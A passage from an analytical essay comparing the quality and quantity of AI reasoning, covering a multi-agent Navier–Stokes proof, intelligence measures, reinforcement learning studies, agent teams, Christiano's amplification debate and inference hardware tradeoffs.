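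Work on the Navier–Stokes problem used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so most of the writing went into the agents' own work. A single agent writing 50 tokens a second would need 82 years to produce as much. Using many agents therefore saved a great deal of time if the proof required anything like that much thinking, but it may not have, since agents in such a large search are likely to duplicate one another's work and follow many approaches that fail. The price was modest for a result of this importance. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put it at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the tokens for all the problems, about 300 billion, would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, or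 about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

The agents also built on human work. As Quanta Magazine explains, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a breakdown out of infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow. Their construction needed an external force that was not smooth, and the remaining task was to find a smooth one. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge took up this approach with the help of AI and solved a version of the Euler problem before OpenAI announced its result. OpenAI's agents solved Euler by different means, but their Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, Scientific American reports.

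The run doesn't show how much of the proof was due to having 10,000 agents, because OpenAI also used a much better model, and Zarov and colleagues note that nobody attempted the problem with a single agent. Separating the two effects would require at least four runs, with the older and newer models each working as one agent and as 10,000, all with the same instructions and human help. If the older model, GPT-6 Astra, had also succeeded with 10,000 agents, the better model would not have been necessary. If one copy of the new model had succeeded with the same 130 billion tokens, the large team would have contributed only speed. Communication between the agents may not have mattered, since Lean could have picked out a correct proof from separate attempts. A fifth run, with 10,000 copies of the new model that never exchanged a message, would test this.

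OpenAI published only one of these five runs. The Euler solution is some evidence that the model matters, because a group one-hundredth the size found it within days of the model's arrival. But the problem is easier, and the group was still a team of a hundred agents.

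## What makes reasoning better, and how is it measured?

One mind can reason better than another by finding more useful concepts, choosing better approaches, holding more in mind at once, or noticing more of its own mistakes. Researchers have tried to measure overall reasoning ability in several ways, but a single score rarely shows whether the weaker mind needs more time or lacks an ability.

### Concepts, judgement, memory and errors

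A well-known puzzle shows the value of the right concept. Two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the solver has to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares. Someone who tries one arrangement after another will keep failing without knowing whether the next might work, but thinking about colour shows that none will. Every domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other.

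Good judgement shortens a search. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and each step offers ten plausible options, so there are 10^20 possible sequences. A mathematician who can narrow the options to two at each step has about a million sequences left, roughly 100 trillion times fewer.

Noticing errors matters most in long arguments. If each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time, the whole argument is right only 37% of the time. A reasoner who catches and corrects nine errors out of ten gets the whole argument right 90% of the time. A large working memory also helps, because a contradiction between page 3 and page 90 is easier to notice with both pages in mind.

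People can partly make up for a poor memory by taking notes, and for carelessness by rechecking their work. There is no such routine for finding a new concept or choosing a promising approach, so these parts of quality are harder to replace with extra time.

Bostrom's comparison of humans with other animals supports the claim that a gap in quality can be wide and that more time and teaching may not close it. His example of amusia, the inability to recognise tunes, supports a different claim, that a mind can lack one ability and have the rest. Such a narrow gap may be easier to work around, since someone with amusia could still identify a tune from a list of its notes.

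AI models also have uneven abilities. *More compute, more capability*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that newer models do better than their predecessors on average but worse on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that answers an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a board game or a stock market. Their measure gives every agent π a single number:

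Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Under this definition, an agent's intelligence is its average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. With equal weights, the sum could be infinite because there are infinitely many environments.

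Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. K also depends somewhat on the choice of programming language. But the measure defines an ideal agent, which has the highest possible score and would need unlimited computation. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, call this agent Universal AI and treat it as the end point of a continuum of machine intelligence.

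The measure ranks any two agents, but the ranking does not show how they differ. Suppose there are only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. One agent earns 75% of the reward in the first and nothing in the others. Another earns nothing in the first and all of the reward in the other two. Both score 0.375. If the first agent improves slightly in the first environment, it ranks higher, but it still cannot do two tasks that the other does perfectly.

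The measure also gives complex tasks very little weight. An environment whose shortest program is 100 bits longer than another's has about 10^30 times less weight, so even the only agent able to handle the more complex one would gain almost nothing from it. Finally, the measure sets no time limit on the agent's actions. An agent that finds a move by trying every possibility scores the same as one that sees it immediately, so the measure cannot separate the quality of thinking from the amount.

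### Score against cost

A more practical test is to plot each system's score against the money, time or computation it uses. The invented figures below compare a strong model with two weaker ones.

| Spending per task | Strong model | Weaker model A | Weaker model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| $10 | 60 | 40 | 34 |
| $100 | 80 | 60 | 39 |
| $1,000 | 90 | 80 | 40 |

Model A matches the strong model's scores in the table up to 80, but at ten times the price. This is a difference in cost, so cheaper or faster computers would let A do what the strong model does today. Model B differs from the strong model in quality, because its curve flattens at about 40 and no realistic amount of money would raise it to 60. If two systems' curves cross, which one is better depends on the budget.

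Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, gives an example of how models trained with less computation can need more tokens to reach the same score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,000 tokens to score 70%. The best models trained with a tenth as much computation needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many.

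Results on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, look more like a gap in quality. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models up to 10 million tokens per problem. As the token budget grew, the scores of the two oldest models levelled off early, while those of the later models mostly kept rising. Newer models solved more of the problems in at least two attempts, but did not use significantly fewer tokens on the ones they solved. The evidence is limited because the test used only twelve problems.

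A curve can also flatten because the test software limits the number of steps or summarises the model's earlier work badly. A curve may stay flat for a long time and then rise. AISI built a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In a test that stopped at 10 million, every model would have seemed unable to complete it. AISI therefore treats the last point on a rising curve as a lower bound on ability.

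With enough attempts, even random typing would eventually produce any proof, so the distinction between cost and quality depends on which budgets are feasible.

### TasteVal

Researchers often call good judgement about research "taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of it, the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The model being tested describes an experiment in words instead of writing code. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out on one processor and reports the results, and the model then designs the next experiment. This setup keeps the tested models' programming skill from affecting the comparison.

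The eight tasks come from AI research and include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts had the same coding agent and limits as the models: 40 hours of processor time and 120 hours overall. The best human attempt on each task was the standard for comparison.

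Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much processor time each side needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, if an expert needed all 40 hours, the model would need about 17. The model's runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

Part of this advantage may come from speed. The limit on processor time did not count the model's own thinking, so it could write any number of tokens between experiments. To test the effect of more thinking, Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Claude Opus 5.0 keep working during each experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had ended. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the confidence interval included no gain, and it was no longer significantly behind Opus 5.5. This cost 42% more than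 running Opus 5.5, so at least some of the gap between the two models may be a difference in cost.

TasteVal also shows that judgement can be strong in one respect and weak in another. Models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any smaller improvement. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

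None of the classified experiments introduced a component that was new to the literature. The stronger runs mostly combined or modified known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their final submissions, 20% adjusted standard recipes, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified them. The result is therefore evidence of better judgement within known methods, but little evidence of who would be better at finding new concepts.

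The tasks also had an unusually clear measure of success, whereas research often lacks a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the experts had worked with the scoring method.

In a different test, TASTE, models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with its experts' preferred answers 77% of the time. Its model Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. TASTE compares models' choices with people's opinions before anyone has done the research, while TasteVal uses the results of experiments. Choosing a problem may also be harder for models than choosing experiments once they have one.

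### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Developers first train a *base model* to predict text. They then often use *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts many problems, a verifier marks the answers, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. RL clearly raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it more likely to find answers it could already find.

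Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Plotting it against k shows how the score changes with the number of attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after RL it always solves the first and never the second. With one attempt, its average success rate rises from 5% to 50%. With a hundred attempts, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model's average is still 50%.

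*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one correct derivation for 24 of them. They concluded that RL mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, and can even narrow the range of problems it solves. *Distillation*, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger model, improved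 results at every number of attempts.

Later work found that base models do overtake their trained versions, but less often. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested nine published models at the usual token limits and found no case that held up after correcting for the number of models tested. The limits distort the comparison because base models more often run out of tokens before answering. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out in 31% of attempts, compared with 12% for its trained version. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. Two with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss up to 128 attempts.

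The losses came from 2–3% of problems, on which the trained model had settled on a wrong answer. For example, one base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Yang also trained a small model with RL in four ways, and all four versions fell behind the base model near 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. A version trained on worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout, which fits what Yue and colleagues found for distillation.

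RL can improve reasoning substantially by changing only a few of a model's choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model whose score on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after RL. They let the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, about 4% of the time. This mixture scored 18.4%. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered about a third of the gain. Making the base model favour its own most likely solutions did not help on these problems, so RL had done more than strengthen its existing preferences. The base model could evidently carry out most of the steps, and RL improved its judgement at a few important points.

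The case that RL gives models new abilities is strongest where they use tools, because a model may need one search result before it can think of the next search. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required this kind of search. After RL, the agent gained five questions that the base model had never solved and lost one that it had. They present this as a real expansion, but if RL had made no difference, a split at least this uneven among six changes would still happen about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems without tools, the agent gained three and lost three. In *KARL* (2026), an agent trained with RL to search for information did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. That is a large gain in efficiency, but sixteen attempts are too few to show which questions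 the base model could never solve.

On balance, these experiments suggest that much of what RL does for small models is reduce the number of attempts they need to solve problems they could already solve. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small base model solved, within 64 attempts, all 29 school problems that RL had seemed to teach it. Needing fewer attempts still matters when there is no verifier to pick out the one good attempt. The experiments also don't establish a limit for RL in general. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, began with random moves in the board game Go and reached superhuman strength through RL alone. Random moves could in principle produce a perfect game, but nobody could make enough attempts to find one.

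### Equipment or better thought?

Some writers attribute AI's superhuman results to greater speed, more memory and more copies, because they think people already have all the basic operations of thought. They also argue that people should be able to understand any idea, since an expert can explain any sound idea to a patient learner.

Two minds can have the same basic operations and differ in how well they use them. A beginner and a chess grandmaster have the same legal moves, but the grandmaster wins by choosing better ones. The point about explanation has the same weakness as Deutsch's pencil-and-paper argument, because both apply only after someone has found the idea.

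The claim about equipment can also be partly tested by giving two systems the same equipment. McFadyen and colleagues gave older and newer models the same software, tools and token budgets, and the newer ones still solved problems the older ones did not. A sceptic could attribute this to more training or more parameters and count those as equipment too, but "equipment" would then include whatever makes one mind better than another, and the claim would no longer rule out quality superintelligence.

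The sceptics have a stronger case when they compare AI with people. OpenAI's agents wrote far more about the Navier–Stokes problem than any person could, and the models in TasteVal could think far faster than the experts, so neither result shows whether the AI reasoned better or just did more reasoning. To show that it reasoned better, a test would have to give the experts enough time for their scores to stop improving, and the AI would have to score higher than they did.

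## Can many weaker minds replace one stronger mind?

A weaker mind can sometimes match a stronger one by making many attempts, as long as there is a reliable way to pick the best result. The number of attempts needed rises steeply as the gap in quality widens. Without a reliable check, the weaker minds have to divide up the thinking itself, and there is much less evidence that they can do this.

### Repeated attempts

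Suppose a system solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, and a verifier recognises a correct solution. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each independent attempt has a probability p of success. If p is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If p is one in a million, that chance falls to 0.1%, and raising it to 63% takes a million attempts. When p is small, a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts.

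A run of failures is therefore weak evidence about whether to continue. After a thousand failures in a row, one can be fairly confident that p is below 0.3%, but p could still be one in a thousand, one in a million or zero. Another thousand attempts would probably succeed in the first case and would almost certainly fail in the other two.

A low success rate also requires a better verifier. Suppose a check accepts every correct solution and 1% of the wrong ones. If p is one in ten, 92% of the solutions it accepts are correct. If p is one in a thousand, only 9% are, and further attempts don't help, because they add wrong solutions in the same proportion. A proof checker accepts practically no wrong proofs, so it can sift a million attempts, unlike a test suite that misses one bad program in a hundred.

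### The price of a quality gap

Many tasks have a score instead of a simple pass or fail. Suppose the weaker system's scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of N attempts lies near the score that only one attempt in N exceeds. The share of attempts more than u standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−u²/2). Setting this equal to 1/N gives u = √(2 ln N), so

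expected best of N ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln N)

This formula has the right general form but overestimates the best score. For ten attempts, it puts the best score 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, when the exact figure is 1.5. Taken literally, it implies that about 3,000 attempts would match a system whose mean is four standard deviations higher. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more accurate approximation from the statistician Gunnar Blom, which gives about 20,000 attempts.

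| Stronger system's lead, in standard deviations | Attempts the weaker system needs to match one average attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 450 |
| 4 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 2,000,000 |

Each further standard deviation in the stronger system's lead multiplies the number of attempts weaker systems need to match it by a larger factor. The second multiplies it by about 7, and the fifth by about 110. The number also rises if the stronger system makes several attempts of its own. If it leads by two standard deviations and makes ten attempts, weaker systems need about 3,100 attempts to match it, or 310 for each of its own.

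These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve, and Wang and colleagues provide data to check this from about 100 AI agents working separately on each of 12 tasks. On one task, sorting the nodes of a network into classes, the agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. The exact calculation for a bell curve predicts 81.7 for the best of a hundred, and the actual figure was 81.5. On a puzzle about placing advertisements, the same calculation predicts 107, above the maximum score of 100, while the best agent scored about 77. Many runs had failed badly, which inflated the standard deviation without making good runs more likely. When agents wrote a program for an AI chip, their scores piled up just below 12, a ceiling that more attempts cannot lift a system past. The best of a hundred reached 11.8 instead of the predicted 15.5.

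Attempts also have to differ. Suppose half of the variance in scores comes from something that all copies share on a given task, such as the same misreading of the problem. A verifier can then select only on the other half, and matching a lead of three standard deviations takes about 57,000 attempts instead of 450.

### A hundred agents, used in three ways

Making more separate attempts raises the best score by giving more chances for a lucky one, while cooperation can raise the quality of each attempt. Wang and colleagues compared the two by running a hundred agents in three ways: separately, as ten teams of ten, and as one team of a hundred. A verifier picked the best result each time. Most of the agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a small model with 27 billion parameters. Their tasks included completing a formal proof in Lean, finding the source of groundwater pollution, designing a stiff structure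 and attacking a web browser. Each agent had 12 hours, or six for the browser task.

Each team member worked on the whole task in their own workspace, and nobody assigned roles. Members shared a forum where they could post what they had tried and how it had scored. A team's score was that of its best submission.

On 10 of the 12 tasks, ten teams of ten agents beat a hundred agents who never communicated. Their average score across all 12 was 27% higher. A single team of a hundred agents also attempted four of the tasks. The ten smaller teams beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%, and on two of them it did worse than the hundred agents who never communicated.

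| Task | One agent (average) | Best of 100 separate agents | One team of ten (average) | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs in Lean | 3.5 | 19.0 | 23.2 | 54.8 |
| Classifying network nodes | 52.1 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 95.1 |
| Groundwater pollution | 49.1 | 89.3 | 76.5 | 109.0 |
| First chip program | 7.3 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 16.5 |
| Placing advertisements | 62.0 | 77.3 | 74.3 | 77.8 |
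| Second chip program | 0.72 | 2.36 | 1.33 | 2.16 |

A bell curve explains most of this pattern. Choosing from ten attempts instead of a hundred lowers the expected best result by about one standard deviation, if the spread stays the same. Cooperation improves the expected best result when it raises the average by more than that. On the network task, it raised the average by 2.3 standard deviations.

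With a single team of a hundred agents, the verifier has no other team to choose from, so any gain has to come from a higher average. But on all four tasks, the average fell as teams grew from 64 to 100 agents. Copying may be one reason. In one team of nine, after one member posted a new solution, six of the other eight resubmitted it within ten minutes. This spreads progress quickly in a small team, but a large one may settle on a single approach too early. The evidence on very large teams is limited, because the researchers ran a team of a hundred only once or twice per task, and the team's forum index showed each agent only the newest 100 posts and those it had not yet read.

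Cooperation helped most on tasks where agents seldom got far alone but could build on each other's partial results. In the Lean task, the score is the percentage of missing proofs that an agent fills in, and the rest of the team can immediately use any proof one member finds. On the first chip program, an average team of ten outscored the best of a hundred separate agents, so sharing ideas raised scores beyond what repeated separate attempts had reached.

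Cooperation helped little on the advertisement puzzle, since ten separate agents already came within a few per cent of the best score achieved. On the second chip program, almost every attempt failed and scored zero, so the cooperating agents had little to share, and the hundred separate agents did better. The separate agents also did slightly better at designing a method for choosing which data to label.

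Adding a manager or more time did not work as well. When one agent assigned all the work and the other nine could not talk to one another, teams did worse than separate agents on all three tasks compared, partly because workers had to wait for instructions. Avalon-M1's hierarchy had worked better, but its developers had trained it for teamwork and let its agents read one another's records. Doubling a single agent's time from six hours to twelve raised its average score on the network task only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working as a team for six hours each scored 57.4, but the better of two separate agents scored 57.6, so the gain came from the second attempt rather than from communication.

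The advantage of small teams also depends on the model, since teammates have little to improve when a model usually does well alone. With the stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams led at every budget on three of eight tasks, though on one of these the lead shrank from 11% with ten agents to 2% with a hundred. On the other five, teams and separate agents either tied or separate agents did slightly better.

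All 12 tasks had an automatic score because the method depends on choosing the best result. Without such a score, picking a team at random would yield the team average, which on the Lean task is 23.2 instead of 54.8. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best team would then be a separate problem.

### A small model against a stronger one

The same study directly tested whether numbers can replace quality by giving teams of the small model the same budget as agents running OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6-sol. A team of ten small agents cost about $180 in rented hardware, roughly as much as one or two GPT agents. When the budget was enough for five GPT agents, the small model's teams won on four of eight tasks.

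They won on the Lean proofs (52.0 to 47.9), the network task (86.9 to 84.6), mapping underground rock from gravity measurements (29.0 to 19.7), and choosing data to label. GPT-5.6-sol won on groundwater pollution and advertisements, where its average was higher, and on the first chip program, where one run scored an exceptional 20.2. It also won on sharing work among processors (0.78 to 0.77).

On the network task, one GPT-5.6-sol agent scored 83.0 on average, 2.6 standard deviations above the small model's average. By Blom's approximation, it would take about 140 small agents working separately for the best one to match that score, at roughly 20 times the price of the one GPT agent. The best of a hundred fell just short, at 81.5. The small model was far more competitive when its agents cooperated. Three teams cost about as much as five GPT agents and beat them. GPT-5.6-sol gained little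 from its extra runs because they all scored much the same.

The GPT agents worked separately while the small ones worked in teams, so GPT-5.6-sol might have won more often if its agents had also shared a forum. The result also depends on how the small model is priced. At public per-token prices instead of hardware cost, the small model matched or beat GPT-5.6-sol on six of the eight tasks.

### Hard thinking in small steps

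Much important work, such as devising a legal strategy or a new scientific concept, can't be scored automatically. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed that limited minds could still do such work together if they broke it into small enough steps.

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes an idealised version in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, each of whom has copies to help them, and so on. Ought, a research organisation that tested some of Christiano's ideas, reviewed them in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, which describes workers who have 15 minutes each. One example task is to read a book and explain why somebody in it acted as they did. A worker could ask assistants what happened in each chapter, and those assistants could ask others about individual pages. A more ambitious task is to write a paper that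 substantially advances research on language-processing software.

If every worker in such a tree asks ten questions and the tree goes six levels below the top, it contains 1,111,111 workers. Together they think for about 140 working years, though none spends more than 15 minutes on the problem.

Christiano meant this as a way to train AI safely. A system would first learn to imitate a person, a team of its copies would then tackle harder problems, and the next system would learn to imitate the team. He hoped each round would increase ability without introducing harmful aims.

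In a written exchange with Paul Christiano in 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky said it was far from obvious that any number of people with an IQ of 90, living for one day each, could add up to a much smarter mind, and he wasn't sure they would ever invent the wheel.

His main example was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus. Suppose each worker starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. A worker who needs calculus to see the next step won't have time to learn it, and no everyday metaphor conveys enough of the idea to design anything with it. The workers could instead follow rules they don't understand, like a dog trained to operate a computer, but as with Deutsch's pencil and paper, somebody has to find the rules first.

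Christiano agreed that such a team can do no better than one person who thinks for as long as they like. He didn't think this was a serious limit, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even when each has only a short time. He thought the disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided, and suggested settling it with experiments on simple tasks where the two of them expected different results.

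This reply does not address Yudkowsky's example. One person who thinks for a hundred years can spend the first two learning calculus and use it for the other 98, while a worker with one day has to get the same understanding from a message. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos "could do nice things", so his objection depends heavily on the time limit and on how able the workers are. The objection is weaker against present language models, which already know calculus when they start, but it still applies to new concepts developed during the work, since each new copy would have to learn them from notes.

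Some complicated work divides well, as assembly lines show. But Christiano's proposal fails on any problem with even one essential part that nobody can divide.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

To test one part of the proposal, Ought (2020) examined whether people who each see only a fragment of an argument can judge it together. An expert read a full Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine the argument. At least four judges rated each step without seeing the review or the other steps, and a claim passed only if all of its steps did.

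Judges who saw a claim without any evidence could only guess, and were right about 20 of 51 claims. Ought collected 2,722 ratings for the 49 complete arguments. The method classified 69% of claims correctly with sub-claims and quotations, compared with 65% when quotations supported the main claim directly and 55% with no evidence. It accepted only 11 claims, 10 of which were true, and missed 14 of the 24 true claims.

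These figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose how to combine the ratings after seeing the results. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so this choice had a large effect. Two other reasonable settings gave 59% and 55%. The data also don't show that the extra layer of sub-claims helped.

The judges' mistakes are more informative than the averages. One was accepting the false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations described them as "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. Anyone who read the whole review would have known that they were older, since one was a college graduate, but the clues were too scattered to fit in a short quotation. Judges also failed to notice when evidence was missing, which contributed to eight of the nine false claims they accepted under one setting. The opposing expert could not point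 out these gaps because rebuttals could only be quotations.

True claims failed for a related reason. One review described a heroine's bad day in a way that made the film sound good, but no single sentence gave much evidence of its quality. Splitting the paragraph into pieces lost the information it conveyed as a whole.

This supports Yudkowsky's side of the argument, but only weakly, because Ought had not yet tried the improvements it proposed: larger trees, rebuttals in the experts' own words and better training for judges. On the other hand, the experiment did not test what may be the harder half of the job, dividing each argument into steps. Experts who had read the entire review did that, while a true test of Christiano's idea would leave it to people with 15 minutes and no overview. Even with this help, the group struggled with a text that one person can read in a few minutes.

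### Billions of human-level minds

A large enough group of weaker minds could still make up for the limits of each one. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine millions or billions of human-level AI systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's. They find it hard to argue that such a collective would not amount to superintelligence, even though no single system would be smarter than a person.

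One test for superintelligence is whether a machine can achieve more in about a year than tens of thousands of experts can in ten. Fifty thousand experts would put in 500,000 years of work in ten years. A billion systems thinking a hundred times faster than people would put in 100 billion years of work in one year, or 200,000 times as much.

However, each of these systems would only match the median person, while their opponents are experts. Speed closes part of this gap, because each system would have a subjective century to study and could acquire any expertise that comes from learning. Speed would also ease the time limit that troubled Yudkowsky. This still leaves the original question of whether a century of study would give a median mind the ideas of an exceptional one. And because the argument relies on speed as well as numbers, it provides little evidence about what a billion systems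 at ordinary speed would achieve.

Genewein and colleagues also expect AI organisations to coordinate better than human ones. The head of a company made up of AI systems could almost literally talk to every employee, and would need fewer layers of managers. But they leave open whether identical copies gain much from working together, since human groups benefit partly from their members' different specialities.

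For some problems, every known method takes exponentially longer as the problem grows, so extra computing power helps little. If a search has to try every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices, a billion times as much computing power lets it handle only 30 more choices, because 2^30 is about a billion. A good rule for ruling out bad combinations early can help far more. Chess programs, too, improved through cleverer search as well as faster computers. A large enough collective would outperform any human organisation at work that divides well, and so might deserve to be called superintelligent, while remaining stuck on problems that a better idea would solve.

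### When numbers are enough

Dividing a task into parts and checking each one can make a weak mind much more likely to succeed. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps in order, and a weak mind finds each step in one attempt out of ten. It would write the whole proof correctly about once in 10^20 attempts. If a checker can confirm each step before the next one begins, the weak mind needs about ten attempts per step, or 200 altogether. This works only if someone states the steps as separate goals and the checker can judge each step, not just the finished proof. The attempts also have to vary, since copies that all misunderstand the same step will keep failing at it.

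The number of attempts a proof takes depends mostly on its least likely step. If 19 of the 20 steps take ten attempts each and the other needs an idea the weak mind has once in a trillion attempts, the proof takes about a trillion attempts. A stronger mind that has the idea once in a hundred attempts would need fewer than 300, even if it were no better at the other 19 steps.

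## Should computing power buy more copies, faster copies or a better model?

A company with a fixed stock of AI chips can run many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones. It can also use the chips to train a better model, which leaves less chip time for running models. The best choice depends on the tradeoffs the hardware allows between number of copies, speed and quality, and on how much each helps with the work.

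### Why faster copies mean fewer copies

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to move the model's weights from memory to the processors that do the arithmetic. With large models this reading often takes longer than the arithmetic. Operators therefore run copies in a *batch*, so that one reading of the weights produces the next token for every copy in it. But each copy also has a *cache*, a stored record of the text it has processed so far, and the chip has to read every cache separately. If the weights take up W terabytes and each cache K terabytes, and the chip reads R terabytes a second, then in a batch of B copies

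tokens per second for each copy = R / (W + B × K)

Doubling the batch slows each copy by less than half, so total output rises. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) calculates this effect for 1,000 hypothetical 2027 chips running a 10-trillion-parameter model. The weights occupy 5 terabytes, each cache occupies about 0.025 terabytes, and a chip reads 720 terabytes a second. The top and bottom rows below are Dean's two extremes, and the middle rows follow from the same formula.

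| Arrangement of 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip runs 440 copies | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Each chip runs 200 copies | 200,000 | 72 | 14.4 million |
| Each group of ten chips runs 200 copies | 20,000 | 720 | 14.4 million |
| Each group of ten chips runs 10 copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Going from one extreme to the other makes each copy 30 times faster, but leaves 440 times fewer copies and cuts total output by a factor of about 15. Most of that loss comes from the tiny batches. Ten chips that share one set of weights can each read a tenth of it at once, which speeds up every copy without wasting any reading, but the chips must then exchange data for every token. Dean assumes that ten chips can do this without delay, and expects the exchange to become a bottleneck if a model is spread over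 many more.

Very large batches run into a different limit, because at some point the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Engineers find that point with the *roofline model*, which Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, describe as a comparison between a chip's peak rate of arithmetic and the rate at which its memory can supply work. The research group Epoch AI gives figures for Nvidia's GB200 rack: 576 terabytes read per second and 720 million billion operations, or 1,250 operations for every byte. If each weight takes up half a byte and needs two operations per token, the arithmetic catches up at a batch of about 300, leaving the caches aside. Beyond that, another copy only slows down the rest. (Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, which raises the figure.)

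Memory also limits how many copies a rack can run and how fast each one runs. A GB200 rack holds 13.4 terabytes, and reading all of it takes 23 milliseconds, so a rack full of weights and caches can give each copy about 43 tokens a second. That is just above the 35 that Epoch AI takes as the minimum for a user. The newer GB300 rack holds 20.7 terabytes but reads no faster, so a full one would give each copy only 28. The extra memory makes room for more copies without making any of them faster. Operators can exceed these speeds by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check the guesses in one pass.

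### The price of speed

AI companies now sell speed separately. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a million output tokens cost $40 at standard speed and $80 in a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic runs the same model in both modes, so the quality of the answers stays the same. At top speed, a fast copy writes 2.5 times as many tokens an hour at twice the price per token, so it costs five times as much to run. The budget for 100 standard copies therefore covers only 20 fast ones, which together write half as much.

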